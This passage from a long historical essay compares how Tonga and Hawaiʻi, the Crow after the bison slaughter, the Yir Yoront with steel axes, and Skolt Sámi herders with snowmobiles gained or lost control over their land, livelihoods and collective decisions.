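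Tongans usually trace the ban to their king's visit to Sydney, where he saw Aboriginal people living without land. Gonschor dates the visit to 1853, but the present king dated it to 1863 in a speech for the constitution's 150th anniversary (PMN, *Tonga's King calls for economic freedom and legacy of constitution*, 2025). The story is plausible, but the earlier king also meant the ban to weaken strong rival chiefs (Ward and Kingdon, *Right and Privilege in Tongan Land Tenure*, 2009).

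### The British protectorate

Tupou I knew he could not fight a European navy, so he relied on treaties. Germany, whose merchants handled much of Tonga's trade, signed one on equal terms in 1876. Britain followed in 1879 but insisted on exempting its subjects from Tongan courts. The German treaty had a most-favoured-nation clause, so Germans could then claim the same exemption.

British officials used their treaty to interfere in Tonga's finances and government. Baker became premier in 1880. In 1885 he and the king broke with the Methodist leadership in Australia and set up a national church, and they persecuted Tongans who refused to join. In 1890 a British naval force deported Baker, who was a British subject, and made the king appoint a premier the settlers liked.

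Tonga still had some room to play Germany against Britain until 1899, when the two powers settled their claims in the Pacific. Britain gave up its claims in Samoa, and Germany left Tonga to Britain. In 1900 another British force compelled the new king, Tupou II, to sign a "friendship treaty" that gave Britain control of Tonga's foreign affairs. A 1905 amendment formally allowed Britain to intervene in domestic matters too.

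Even so, the king, cabinet, legislature and land law remained in place. Britain kept a consul in Tonga and never appointed a governor. Gonschor considers this the least intrusive imperial regime in Oceania. Tonga recovered control of its foreign relations in 1970 without having to create a new state.

### Why the outcomes differed

Economic and strategic value probably explains most of the difference. Gonschor credits Tonga's survival mainly to Tupou I's long life and the islands' marginal place in European trade. Tonga had no sugar boom and nothing as valuable to a navy as Pearl Harbor. Samoa, Tonga's neighbour, had better plantation land, an excellent harbour and more shipping, and Germany and the United States divided it in 1899. But Samoa also lacked a stable central government, which could explain its fate equally well.

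The number of settlers matters less than their wealth and connections. A few thousand Americans could not outvote Hawaiians under the old rules, so the Hawaiian League changed the rules by threat of force. Settlers in Tonga also called on their home governments, but had much less property at stake.

Disease left Hawaiʻi with empty farmland and a shortage of labour, and both helped the plantations. Early population figures for Tonga are poor, but it seems to have avoided a collapse as severe as Hawaiʻi's. But population cannot have decided the outcome by itself, since Tonga had only about 20,000 people in 1900, half the number of Hawaiians in 1890.

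Rivalry among the foreign powers protected Tonga only until they made a deal with each other. In 1843 Britain and France promised not to take possession of Hawaiʻi, but the United States did not join them, so the promise may have unintentionally left it freer to act there.

The role of land law is harder to judge. Banner thinks land sales created the class of rich American landowners who drove the overthrow, but also that refusing to sell might have provoked a settler revolt decades earlier. Tonga's ban was easier to keep because fewer foreigners wanted the land.

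A ban on sales also does not protect land from a state that takes over the government. In 1864 Hawaiʻi's supreme court ruled that the king's lands could pass only to the next monarch, and in 1865 the legislature made it illegal to sell them. This stopped careless kings from losing the lands. After annexation, Liliʻuokalani sued the United States for them, but in 1910 an American court held that they had belonged to her office and were therefore public property. Kamehameha III's carefully planned registration did not save them, although the United States respected the titles of other Hawaiian landowners.

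Hawaiʻi adopted the stronger party's constitution, schools, courts and diplomacy early and well but still lost its independence. Tonga, a weaker kingdom, borrowed slowly and selectively and lost less. Together they refute the general rule that earlier and fuller adoption always protects independence better. But the kingdoms differed in at least five relevant ways, and we can't tell how much each difference contributed by comparing only two cases. The cases also aren't independent, since Tonga had Hawaiʻi's constitution to copy.

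Hawaiʻi and Tonga lost control of their foreign affairs within two years of each other, which suggests that land law had more effect on who owned the land than on who held sovereignty. But Tongans still held their land and ran most of their own government, which made control of foreign affairs much easier to recover.

### The price of Tonga's path

Much of the power that Tonga protected belonged to the king and a small nobility. Hawaiʻi's 1864 constitution favoured the crown more than the one it replaced, and Gonschor notes that Tonga's version was more authoritarian still. Tupou I chose which chiefs became hereditary nobles with seats in the legislature, largely to reward those whose support he needed, and the other chiefs lost their standing. Amendments in 1914, under the British protectorate, gave royal appointees control of the legislature.

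Until the 1980s, Tonga had few organisations outside the church and the aristocracy to press for change. Better schooling and a growing population of Tongans overseas then helped a democracy movement to form. Riots in 2006 destroyed much of the centre of the capital. According to Commonwealth Governance's *Constitution of Tonga*, the monarch held executive power until the reforms of 2010. The legislature now chooses the prime minister, but 33 nobles still elect nine of its 26 members.

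The land law kept foreigners from buying land in Tonga, but it also left commoners dependent on those who held the estates. Men, but not women, become entitled to a plot at 16. There is no longer enough land for everyone, and younger sons often have to ask the local noble for a share.

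## The Crow and the end of the bison: loss of livelihood and of meaning

Tonga's land law protected people who lived by farming. The Crow, whose country lay in what is now Montana and Wyoming, lived by hunting bison, and land was much less useful to them without the herds. An 1868 treaty left them a reservation of about 8 million acres. Within fifteen years the bison were gone, and the Crow depended heavily on rations that government agents could withhold.

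### Horses, guns and the bison economy

People had hunted bison on the Plains on foot for at least 10,000 years before Spanish colonists brought horses to the continent. Horses then spread north, probably along Native trade routes. A mounted hunter could follow a moving herd and carry home far more meat, so some peoples gave up farming to live by hunting. Guns came mainly from French and British fur traders to the north and east. Groups that had both horses and guns could take hunting grounds from groups that did not.

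*The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) describes the bison-hunting nations as some of the wealthiest peoples in North America. They made clothing and lodges from the hides and tools from the bones. They also mixed dried meat with fat and berries to make pemmican, which kept for years and fed them through bad seasons.

Some of this wealth came at other peoples' expense. The Lakota, or western Sioux, moved onto the Plains in the eighteenth century and broke the power of farming peoples on the Missouri River whom smallpox had weakened. By 1850 they and their allies controlled much of the country between the Platte and Yellowstone rivers, including land they had fought the Crow for. White (1978), in *The Expansion of the Western Sioux*, argues that for most tribes of the northern and central Plains, the crucial invasion of the period may have been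 by the Sioux rather than by whites. Sioux expansion helps explain why the Crow later sided with the United States.

The herds were shrinking well before the great slaughter. Ostler (1999), in *They Regard Their Passing As Wakan*, dates the start of a sharp decline to the early 1840s. Many historians attribute it to Native hunting, drought and disease. Ostler accepts that hunting contributed but thinks some historians blame Plains peoples too much. The Sioux also disagreed about the cause. In 1868 a Yanktonai leader, Thunder Bull, contradicted others who blamed the whites and said that his own people's guns were driving the game away.

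### A slaughter of little more than ten years

In *Buffalo Hunt*, the economist M. Scott Taylor (2011) estimates that hunters killed 10 to 15 million bison on the Plains in little more than a decade, leaving fewer than 100. He traces the slaughter to a method, developed by tanners in England and Germany in 1871, that first let industrial tanners make saleable leather from bison hides. Plains peoples had long tanned the hides by hand, but the work was slow. By one of his estimates, the United States shipped a million hides to Britain and France in 1875 alone.

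M. Scott Taylor finds that the price of hides hardly fell as hunters flooded the market, so hunting remained profitable. If the price had fallen, hunters might have stopped earlier. Nobody effectively owned the herds, so a hunter who spared an animal left it for someone else to shoot.

History News Network also cites the accurate, large-bore rifles that came on the market towards the end of the Civil War. The Union Pacific Railroad, finished in 1869, carried hunters in and hides out. The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* credits the historian William Dobak with the point that railways sped up the killing but may not have been essential to it. On the Canadian prairies, the herds were gone by about 1880, before the transcontinental railway arrived. In the United States, hunters had destroyed the southern herd by 1879 and almost all of the northern one by 1883.

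### The government's share of the blame

The historian David Smits argued in 1994 that Army commanders encouraged the slaughter of bison to force Plains nations onto reservations. His evidence, as described by the local newspaper Connect Savannah, includes a military journal's 1869 report that General William Tecumseh Sherman had talked of sending ten regiments to shoot bison until too few were left to support Native people. It also includes an 1868 letter to Sherman in which General Philip Sheridan wrote that the government should make resisting warriors poor by destroying their "stock", which Smits takes to include bison as well as horses.

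Dobak replied that the documents do not show such a policy. The first of these items is a second-hand report of a conversation, and the second may refer only to horses. The Army on the Plains was also small and scattered, whereas thousands of commercial hunters had a strong motive to kill. Exports from the northern herd were only a tenth of those from the southern one. One explanation Feir and colleagues mention is that soldiers in the north killed bison without selling the hides, but a smaller herd could also explain the difference. The evidence shows that senior officers welcomed the slaughter and that some encouraged their men to join in, but it does not show that the Army did most of the killing.

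The stronger case against the government rests on its failure to enforce its own treaties, not on secret orders. In the late 1860s it signed treaties in which Plains nations gave up large areas of land, and many of these treaties promised to protect their hunting from settlers. The government then failed to keep the hide hunters out. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to protect the bison, but President Ulysses S. Grant let it lapse without his signature. M. Scott Taylor calls European demand and American policy failure "jointly responsible" for the slaughter. Enforcing the treaties could at least have slowed it, even though the new technology had made it profitable.

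Sioux leaders told American negotiators much the same at the time. Iron Shell, a Brulé chief, said in 1868 that the game would return if the Americans went home. The negotiators reported that the Indians thought they had supernatural powers over the bison. Ostler thinks the negotiators could understand the demand perfectly well but preferred to ignore it.

### What the loss cost

Feir and colleagues measured the effects by comparing 23 nations that lost the bison in the rapid slaughter with 106 that had never relied on them. They used a map of the herds' range in 1870 to identify the nations exposed to the slaughter, and anthropologists' accounts of what each nation ate to determine which relied on bison. Nations that lived among the herds but mostly farmed, such as the Mandan, did not count as reliant.

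| Outcome | Evidence | Bison nations compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Nearly 9,000 people, measured around 1890–1903 | Lost 2–3 cm, about the whole of their earlier advantage |
| Child mortality | 1900 census, mothers born after the slaughter began | 16 percentage points higher |
| Men reporting an occupation | 1900 census, ages 20–65 | 19 percentage points lower |
| Income per head | Reservations, 1945–2019 | About 25 per cent lower |

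(The economists' 2022 working paper gave larger gaps of 29.7 points for occupation and 28 per cent for income, which they later revised.)

The height result has the best design. Feir and colleagues compared people born before and after the bison disappeared, and checked whether the difference was greater in bison nations than elsewhere, so lasting differences between nations cannot explain the result. But everyone born after the 1886 cut-off was a child or teenager when anthropologists measured them, so the result depends on adjusting properly for age. The measurements also leave out children who had already died. If those children would have been fairly short, the true loss was between 2 and 3.5 cm.

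The census figures have no such before-and-after comparison. They rely on controls for differences in geography, culture and colonial history, and an unmeasured difference might account for part of them. However, another result also points to hunger. People born in bison nations after the slaughter began were more likely to be female than those born elsewhere, as expected if mothers were malnourished, because male foetuses and newborns are more fragile.

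The income gap showed no sign of closing between 1945 and 2019. The economists estimate it at 0.247 in the natural logarithm of income, which they round to 25 per cent, though the exact conversion is about 22 per cent. The estimate barely changed when they allowed for the quality of farmland, the dust storms of the 1930s or the Dawes Act of 1887, which divided reservations into private plots.

Feir and colleagues also find that legal differences in self-governance do not explain why bison nations are poorer. The gap fell only from 0.247 to 0.225 when they accounted for which nations had adopted a constitution under a federal law of 1934 and which had agreements to run their own services. Whether self-government helps tribal nations is a separate question, which other studies address directly.

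The gap shrank more, to 0.168, and became less certain when the economists controlled for colonial history, such as when a nation ceded its land and whether the government had forced it to share a reservation with others. Some of the lasting poverty may therefore be due to how the United States treated these nations rather than to the loss of the bison.

The main comparison leaves out nations that lost the bison gradually, so it cannot show how much of the harm was due to speed.

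### Why bison nations did not catch up

People whose industry collapses usually move away or take up other work. Federal agents made both difficult. Native Americans generally needed an agent's permission to leave a reservation. The government paid for farming, while some agents resisted cattle ranching, which might have suited former bison hunters better. The economists' 2019 draft attributed the lasting poverty to these restrictions. The published version gives more weight to credit, because people had to borrow for anything the government would not fund.

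By 1930 men from bison nations were about as likely as other Native men to work in agriculture, but 11 percentage points less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction. Among men from bison nations with a recorded industry, those whose reservations were farther from the nearest bank in 1870 were less likely to do such work. Bison nations farther from those early banks were also poorer between 1989 and 2019.

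The link with recent income is fairly weak. It barely passes a lenient test of statistical significance, and fails once the economists control for population density in 1870. Banks also opened where business was already promising. Access to credit is a plausible reason why some nations recovered better than others, but the study does not establish how much it mattered.

### "After this nothing happened"

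Data on income and height don't measure whether people's lives still made sense to them. The best-known evidence on that question is a remark by the Crow chief Plenty Coups (1848–1932). He told his biographer, Linderman, a great deal about his youth but would not talk about the years after the bison were gone. He said that when the bison went away, his people's hearts "fell to the ground", and "after this nothing happened".

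Lear (2006), in *Radical Hope*, considers what the chief might have meant if he was describing more than sadness. He begins with how the Crow earned admiration. War protected their hunting grounds, and men gained honour by "counting coups", which meant performing recognised feats such as striking an enemy fighter or stealing a horse from inside an enemy camp. A warrior could also plant a coup-stick in the ground in front of the enemy, and then had to hold that spot or die. Because the Crow followed the herds, their boundaries moved with them, and Lear explains the planted stick as a way of making enemies recognise a boundary.

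These standards shaped the lives of people who never fought. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow early in the twentieth century, reported that both girls and boys got their names from a famous man's exploits. Women gained honour from their husbands' deeds and displayed the men's weapons in public.

Counting coup depended on an enemy who was competing for the same hunting grounds and understood what the planted stick meant. Once there were no herds to compete for and no wars between tribes, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but doing so no longer claimed or defended anything. A ban on fighting alone would not have made counting coup impossible, because a man could have defied the ban and counted coup at greater risk.

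Other roles lost their purpose too. In The New York Review of Books, Charles Taylor asks what being a father could mean to a man who could not pass on a warrior's skills. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who raised children on the reservation, told Linderman, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand."

Courage was a particular problem because the Crow had defined it so closely by conduct in battle. By that standard alone, a farmer or a man lobbying Congress could be neither brave nor cowardly. Lear turns to Aristotle, who also thought of courage mainly as a battlefield virtue and placed it between cowardice and rashness. Lear draws from this the more general idea that a courageous person faces a dangerous and uncertain situation clearly and acts on the best available understanding of it. Plenty Coups could show that kind of courage outside battle. In 1921 he laid his war bonnet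 and coup-stick on the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, near Washington.

### A dream without a known goal

The Crow customarily sought guidance about the future by going alone into the wilderness, fasting and hoping for a dream. Plenty Coups did this when he was about nine. He dreamed that bison poured out of a hole in the ground, spread over the plains and vanished. Strange spotted animals that looked like cattle then came out of the same hole. A storm then knocked down every tree in a forest except the one where the chickadee lived. The Crow knew this small bird as a good listener that learned from others' successes and failures.

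The boy told his dream to the elders, and one of them, Yellow Bear, said it meant that white people would take over the country and tribes that fought them would lose. If the Crow listened and learned like the chickadee, he said, they might keep their land.

The dream gave the Crow a reason to think they would survive as a people, but no account of what a good life would then be. Lear calls this radical hope, which is hope for something good that people do not yet have the concepts to describe. The interpretation had authority because the Crow already trusted the procedure that produced it. Interpreting dreams let them discuss a situation outside the range that, in Pettit's terms, they were organised to cope with.

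Charles Taylor is less sure than Lear that people can sustain such hope without a more definite faith, since the Crow believed that God protected them. But Taylor does think their policy was realistic. Plenty Coups said the Crow had allied with the United States because it seemed the only way to save their country, not because they loved white people. He urged young Crow to go to university so that whites could not use superior knowledge to oppress them.

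Hindsight may have shaped the account of the dream, as it may have shaped the omens in the Florentine Codex. Plenty Coups described the dream to Linderman about seventy years later, when everyone knew what had happened to the bison. But a fear of losing the bison is plausible for the late 1850s. A federal agent reported in 1859 that a Lakota chief expected the game to be gone before his people's children grew up. The Lakota holy man Black Elk also recalled that a man named Drinks Water had prophesied in about 1860 that the animals would go back into the earth and the Sioux would starve beside grey houses. Ostler allows that later events may have influenced Black Elk's version, but concludes from the combined evidence that some Lakota did foresee the extinction.

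### Sitting Bull and the Ghost Dance

Lear contrasts Plenty Coups with Sitting Bull, a Lakota leader who considered it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. In 1889 Wovoka, a Paiute prophet in Nevada, began teaching a dance that he said would help bring about a renewed world where the living would rejoin the dead. Many Lakota took up this Ghost Dance in 1890, after Congress broke up their reservation and cut their rations. They expected the bison to return and the whites to disappear.

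Sitting Bull allowed the dance at his camp. In December, police employed by the government killed him while trying to arrest him. Two weeks later, soldiers killed at least 150 Lakota, and perhaps 300, at Wounded Knee.

Lear considers the Ghost Dance wishful because its followers hoped a ritual would bring back their old life. Plenty Coups accepted that the old life was over. Lear says that Plenty Coups and Sitting Bull, the Lakota leader associated with the Ghost Dance, both deserve respect, and he does not rule on which of them was right. Charles Taylor thinks Lear's argument still favours Plenty Coups because he was more in touch with reality.

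The contrast between Plenty Coups and Sitting Bull is too neat. Wovoka also gave his followers practical advice, telling them to work and to live in peace with whites. The hope that the bison would return had not always been a fantasy, since Sioux leaders had made it part of their demands for peace in the 1860s. The two men also had different options. The Crow had some leverage because the Army wanted their scouts against the Lakota, but it had no comparable need of Sitting Bull. The killings at Wounded Knee show what the Army was prepared to do, but they are poor evidence that the Ghost Dancers misunderstood their situation.

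### Did Crow culture end?

Lear's case relies heavily on one sentence from the elderly Plenty Coups, which reached readers through an interpreter and Linderman. According to Linderman's note, Plenty Coups added that Linderman knew that part of his life as well as he did, so he may have meant only that there was no need to tell it. Pretty Shield's remark gives Lear some support, but it also comes through Linderman.

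Lear can reply that he is describing what he calls "a peculiar human possibility", which *The Point* later extended to AI. That possibility doesn't depend on what Plenty Coups had in mind, though any claim about what happened to the Crow does. Some readers with relevant experience also find his claim about the Crow credible. The publisher's page for *Radical Hope* quotes Timothy McCleary, of Little Big Horn College on the Crow reservation, who praises Lear's portrait of the problems Plenty Coups faced, and Mervyn Tano, of the International Institute for Indigenous Resource Management, who thinks the difficulty persists. In Tano's example, a tribe's water specialist may do excellent work and take part in ceremonies without knowing what ideals should go with the role.

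Crow life since the 1880s is harder to reconcile with the idea that the culture died. Ostler, writing about the Sioux, warns against treating any culture as a single closed system, and the Crow kept their language, clans and many ceremonies. In 1887 a young man known as Sword Bearer led a horse raid on the Blackfeet. When the raiders came home they fired their guns around the agency, and Sword Bearer died in the confrontation with soldiers and Crow police that followed. He and his companions evidently still thought a raid was worth attempting, even though the authorities treated it as a crime.

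In the Second World War, Joe Medicine Crow, who had grown up on the reservation, led a party of soldiers under fire, disarmed a German in hand-to-hand fighting and stole horses from an SS unit. Crow elders recognised these as the feats that traditionally made a man a war chief. Their decision suggests that the standard had survived for sixty years with few chances to apply it. This is at odds with Lear's view that counting coups makes sense only in a world of intertribal war, and it supports Dreyfus's distinction between a way of life that has become impossible and one that nobody understands.

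Other practices changed more. The Crow stopped holding their Sun Dance, a prayer for revenge in war, around 1875. In 1941 they took up the Shoshone form and used it to pray for health and soldiers' safety. Crow Fair, which a government agent started in 1904 to encourage farming, became a large annual gathering for dancing, horse racing and family visits. These changes fit Lear's account of hope better than his account of collapse, since people found new purposes for practices they already knew or borrowed from their neighbours.

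The Crow also regained some power over their own affairs. Plenty Coups and younger men who had been to school, among them Robert Yellowtail, repeatedly travelled to Washington to oppose plans to open the reservation to settlers. An Act of 1920 instead divided most of the remaining land among the Crow. Yellowtail became the reservation's federal superintendent in 1934 and brought bison back to it. In 1935 the Crow voted against the form of government Washington was offering tribes. In 1948 they adopted their own constitution, which gave every adult a place in the tribe's council, and they replaced it in 2001.

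It is less clear whether accommodation achieved more than resistance. The Crow avoided a war with the United States, which probably saved many lives. But their reservation has shrunk from 8 million acres to about 2.3 million, and outsiders own or lease much of what is left. The Lakota, who fought, also lost more than half of the reservation they had in 1868. The Crow's record as allies did not let them refuse federal demands. In the 1950s the federal government pressed them to give up land for a dam on the Bighorn River. The government named the dam after Yellowtail, who had led the unsuccessful opposition to it.

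## Steel axes and snowmobiles: single tools that changed who decides

The Crow never chose the trade that destroyed the bison, but the Yir Yoront of Cape York, Australia, and Sámi reindeer herders in Finland each gladly took up a tool that also changed who depended on whom. The Yir Yoront wanted steel axes and sometimes went to great lengths to get them. The Sámi herders bought their own snowmobiles.

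### Who owned a stone axe

The Yir Yoront lived by hunting, fishing and gathering near the mouth of the Coleman River, on the peninsula's west coast. The main account of their axes is Lauriston Sharp's case study in *Human Problems in Technological Change* (1952). Sharp, an American anthropologist, spent 29 months in the area between 1933 and 1935.

Everyone used axes. Women used them most, because they had to cut firewood every day, but only grown men could make one. The wood, bark and gum for the handle were plentiful, and a man could take them from anybody's land. The stone came from quarries about 400 miles to the south, through a chain of trading partners. A Yir Yoront man gave his southern partner a dozen spears, the best of them tipped with stingray barbs, for one axe head. About 150 miles further south, a man could get one for a single stingray spear. Most of this trade took place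 at dry-season gatherings, where hundreds of people met for initiations and other ceremonies.

A man kept his axe with him. His wives and children had to ask for it, use it promptly and return it in good condition. A woman could speak of "your axe" or "his axe" but never "my axe". If she was unmarried or her husband was away, she borrowed from her older brother or father. Young men also borrowed from a father or older brother, but would never have asked a mother's brother, who might become their father-in-law.

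These small requests mattered because the Yir Yoront had no chiefs. In every relationship, even between brothers, one person was senior to the other, but nobody was senior to everyone. People could still burn off grassland, drive game and stage large ceremonies together, because each knew whose lead to follow. Borrowing an axe, often several times a day, reminded women and the young that older men ranked above them.

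The axe also had a place in myth. The community had about two dozen clans, each with hundreds of totems, including animals, kinds of weather, tools and activities such as swimming. People believed that ancestral beings had established all of these at the beginning of the world. The stone axe was a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. Anyone could use an axe in daily life, but only men of that clan could display one or mime its use in ceremonies.

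Such beliefs could keep a tool out. The Yir Yoront knew that people 45 miles to the north had bark canoes, and they had the materials to build their own. They kept swimming across crocodile-infested rivers, holding on to logs, because their ancestors had not had canoes. Sharp thought they would first have needed a myth that gave the canoe to one of their clans. They therefore had some control of entry, meaning the power to accept, refuse or delay a technology before it spreads, but they exercised it through shared belief rather than by debating each case.

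### Axes from the mission

Steel axes got past this barrier easily, probably because people already had axes. The first ones seem to have come through the usual trading partners. In 1915 an Anglican mission moved to a site about three days' walk from the heart of Yir Yoront country. The missionaries sold steel axes and paid for odd jobs with them. At Christmas they gave axes to visitors, including women and children.

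Steel axes lasted longer and did some jobs better, but Sharp saw no improvement in the standard of living. He reported that people used any time they saved to sleep. Their lives changed because they could now get an axe without going through an older man.

A woman who received a steel axe called it "my" axe. Older men remembered the violence of earlier white visitors and were the least willing to go near the mission, so a man could be left with a stone axe while his wives and sons had steel ones, which he had to ask to borrow. Some old men who did stay at the mission stole Sharp's toothpaste to use in magic against the missionaries and the younger men.

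Trading partners mattered less once people could get axes elsewhere. The dry-season gatherings became duller as a result, and people lost interest in the ceremonies. Not every woman gained, since some men offered their wives to near-strangers in return for axes or other goods.

The mission also introduced a new kind of authority, in which one or two white people gave orders to a whole crowd regardless of age, sex or kinship. This did not fit the way Aboriginal people worked together. If a white employer put an Aboriginal man in charge of a gang digging post holes, the men junior to him worked while his seniors slept.

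The Yir Yoront could not say which clan the steel axe belonged to. As an axe, it should have belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. But it came from white people, whom they linked with ghosts, and ghosts belonged to another clan. Sharp believed puzzles like this were making people doubt their myths altogether. He wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He expected the Yir Yoront to lose their totemic beliefs and become anxious, and then perhaps aggressive or apathetic.

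According to Sharp, women and young men readily accepted their new freedom, but it left them confused and insecure. He quotes none of them, and he has much better evidence for the freedom than for the confusion.

### The mission and the cattle frontier

Sharp warned that nobody could isolate the effects of the axe, because so much else was changing. He used the axe to represent European goods in general. Some of the other changes were violent. In 1864 a party of drovers shot and killed about 30 people near the Mitchell River after an attack on their cattle drive. From about 1900 cattlemen raided from the south to abduct people to work as stockmen and house servants. On at least one raid they shot a number of Yir Yoront men and women.

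The mission gave people some protection, including against abduction. According to a Queensland Government history of Kowanyama, the town that grew out of the mission, this strained relations with the owners of nearby cattle stations. Relations were worst after Frank Bowman, of Rutland Plains station, was fatally speared while trying to drive off men he suspected of killing cattle. The missionaries also kept out guns, alcohol and epidemics, and the surrounding government reserve was closed to settlers. So the missionaries, who weakened older men's control over axes, also helped the Yir Yoront stay on their land.

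Sharp based his picture of collapse on demoralised Aboriginal people he had seen on cattle stations and at the edges of frontier towns further south, and he expected the same to happen to the Yir Yoront. But those people had lost control of their land as well as giving up stone axes. The Yir Yoront had steel axes and still had their land, and in the 1930s they were raiding, trading and holding ceremonies much as before. The comparison suggests that losing land did more damage than acquiring axes, though Sharp emphasised the collapse of belief.

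### What John Taylor found

The Australian anthropologist John Taylor was excited by Sharp's paper as an undergraduate and wondered what had become of the Yir Yoront. His follow-up study, *Goods and Gods*, draws on fieldwork between 1968 and 1975 and a return visit in 1988. He worked at Edward River, a mission settlement founded in 1938. Most of the Yir Yoront who had still been living in the bush had moved to Kowanyama, about 65 kilometres to the south, so he mainly met their neighbours, the Kuuk Thaayorre. The study is still a reasonable test of Sharp's forecast, because Sharp had studied both groups and applied his argument to both.

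Adults and children could still name their totems without hesitation, and John Taylor could match the sacred sites they showed him to Sharp's maps. He also found that men still owned the axes and women still had to borrow them, which is hard to reconcile with Sharp's emphasis on women owning axes. But John Taylor gives this only one sentence and no figures, so it is unclear whether women had lost their axes or had never owned many.

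People had also made new myths of the kind Sharp thought they could not make. In one, God tried to teach the ancestors to read and write. They found it too hard, so he took back the books and the guns and left them their spears. People had added an explanation of race to an older myth about a fire in a ceremonial hut, in which white people were those who jumped out first and escaped unburnt. Many people identified the Christian God with Poonchr, a figure from their own myths who lived in the sky.

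Ceremonies had changed more than beliefs. The last large initiation took place in 1946, but people had developed a new ceremony, the house opening. They had customarily abandoned a hut after a death, but they could not do that with the prefabricated houses the government built after 1964. Instead they held a feast and danced scenes from myth, some taken from the old initiation ceremonies, so that another family could move in.

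John Taylor thinks Sharp misunderstood totems. Taylor reads a totem as a label for a mythical event at a particular place, which supported a clan's claim to land there. Sharp had listed more than 220 totems for a clan of about 40 people. If the other 25 clans had as many, there would have been about 5,000, enough to look like a catalogue of everything in the world, which a flood of foreign goods would wreck. On Taylor's reading, though, no clan needed a story for everything. People assumed that Europeans had stories for European things, and said of alcohol that they did not have the story for it and did not yet know how to use it.

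Sharp was closer to the truth about dependence on outsiders. In his thesis, *Of acts and axes* (1984), John Taylor recounts that people in the area asked the Anglicans for a mission of their own, and that those responsible for the land agreed to the site. He believes they wanted a reliable supply of European goods. At first they had some leverage, because the superintendent, J. W. Chapman, could not feed the settlement without their hunting and fishing. By the late 1950s the mission was handing out daily rations of imported food. It then began to replace rations with wages, but in 1966 the average man earned slightly less than a quarter of Queensland's basic wage. White staff organised the work and managed the settlement's money.

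The residents kept some power to decide. They could usually find a way to get rid of a staff member who behaved badly enough, and they still respected the customary rules about who could use land outside the village. The state government, which took over in 1967, said it wanted to turn Edward River into an ordinary country town that no longer needed the government to run it. John Taylor concluded in 1984 that this plan was failing and that Sharp's forecast had been wrong. People had kept some of their fundamental values, but they had also given outside managers a permanent place, an outcome that rations and wages explain better than axes do.

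By 1988 Edward River had widespread alcohol abuse, and fights quite often ended in a killing. John Taylor did not think tradition offered a remedy, but he did not discuss the causes. These troubles are therefore poor evidence for Sharp's theory, which concerned a collapse of belief that had not happened. At Kowanyama, where most of the Yir Yoront had gone, the people received land in trust in 1987, and an Aboriginal council was running the community in 2014, according to the history site Find & Connect.

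### Snowmobiles in Finnish Lapland

The Skolt Sámi are a small group who once lived mostly in what is now north-western Russia. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, recounts that the Soviet Union seized their lands after the Second World War and that many of them eventually settled at Sevettijärvi, in northern Finland. They adopted the snowmobile voluntarily, but they did so little more than a decade after they were forced to move.

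The anthropologist Pertti Pelto lived at Sevettijärvi in 1958–1959, before the first snowmobiles arrived, and later went back to study their effects. *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973) describes a fairly equal community in which herders worked on skis and travelled by reindeer sled. Children received reindeer as gifts, beginning with their first tooth, so a young couple usually had the start of a herd. Herding took skill and a lot of work but little cash.

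The first snowmobiles came to the area in the early 1960s. Within a few years they had almost completely replaced reindeer sleds, and by 1971 nearly every household had one. Herders could now cover long distances in a day, so they spent fewer cold nights away from home. Müller-Wille, who studied nearby Utsjoki, adds that snowmobiles let herders hold more roundups in a season. Adoption was especially fast there because the people promoting snowmobiles led the local reindeer association, which was the body best placed to slow the change.

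| Sevettijärvi | Before snowmobiles | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reindeer per household | 52 | 12 |
| Households with reindeer | Nearly all | About a third |
| Trip to shops in Norway and back | 3 days | 5 hours |
| Cost of herding transport | Mostly labour | About $1,000 for a machine, then $425 a year for fuel and repairs |

According to Pelto, herds shrank partly because the noise and chasing of snowmobiles made reindeer wilder and harder to gather, and probably reduced the number of calves. Families also sold or slaughtered animals to pay for the machines. Those who bought snowmobiles early and could afford repairs did better, and by 1971 one family owned about a third of the community's reindeer. Many of the families who gave up herding could not find other work.

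He called the broader change delocalisation, meaning that people came to depend on energy from far away. Draught reindeer ate local lichen and herders could breed replacements, but snowmobiles needed imported petrol and factory-made parts, at prices no herder could influence. Even the families who prospered lost some control over the resources they lived on.

The change also affected who made decisions. Finnish herders run their roundups through associations in which members with more reindeer have more votes. As a few families came to own a larger share of the animals, they gained a larger share of the votes, although nobody had changed the rules.

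Pelto's figures come from one small community, so they cannot show how much of the decline the snowmobile caused. Bad winters also kill reindeer, and the Skolts were becoming more involved in the cash economy for other reasons. Stammler argues in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?* that the snowmobile was less revolutionary on the Russian tundra. Many Nenets herders there live with their animals all year and still move camp by reindeer sled, so they can use a snowmobile without depending on it for everything.

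Governments have changed Sámi herding too. Itkonen's *Skolt Sami and Industrialization* describes how the Finnish state promoted the industrialisation of Skolt herding from 1995, three decades after the snowmobile arrived. Herding has nevertheless survived. Mazzullo and Strauss-Mazzullo's *From Nomadism to Ranching Economy* reports that Finnish Sámi herders cannot live on reindeer alone, but that owning reindeer has become more important as a symbol of Sámi self-determination.

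### Sensible for each person, costly for the group

Each Skolt household had good reasons to buy a snowmobile, but together their purchases made herding, which almost any family could once afford, too expensive for most. No Skolt meeting had voted for this. A group can lose a power in this way even when every member who adopts a technology is acting sensibly.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose 20 herders on skis each earn 10 a year. A snowmobile earns its owner an extra 3 after costs, but it also makes the reindeer wilder, which costs every herder, including the owner, 0.5. Each herder therefore gains 2.5 by buying one, whatever the others do. But once all 20 have bought one, each has gained 3 and lost 10, and so earns only 3 a year. A herder who then went back to skis would earn 0.5.

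The herders could avoid this outcome by agreeing to limit the number of machines, but they would have to act early. Once people stop training draught reindeer and the herds learn to run from engines, the herders can't return to the old method. Māori clans had faced a more dangerous version of the same problem with muskets. Some writers on AI expect competition to put similar pressure on firms and governments.

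The steel axe did not trap its users in this way, because a woman who got one did not make other women worse off, and they could all gain by having their own. The older men lost out because women no longer needed their permission. There would be little reason to regret the decline of axe lending if it had only kept women and boys subordinate, but the trade in stone had also helped to bring hundreds of people together for ceremonies. Someone who accepted a steel axe at a Christmas party did not choose to weaken those gatherings, and nobody asked the group whether it wanted to.

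### How the Amish decide

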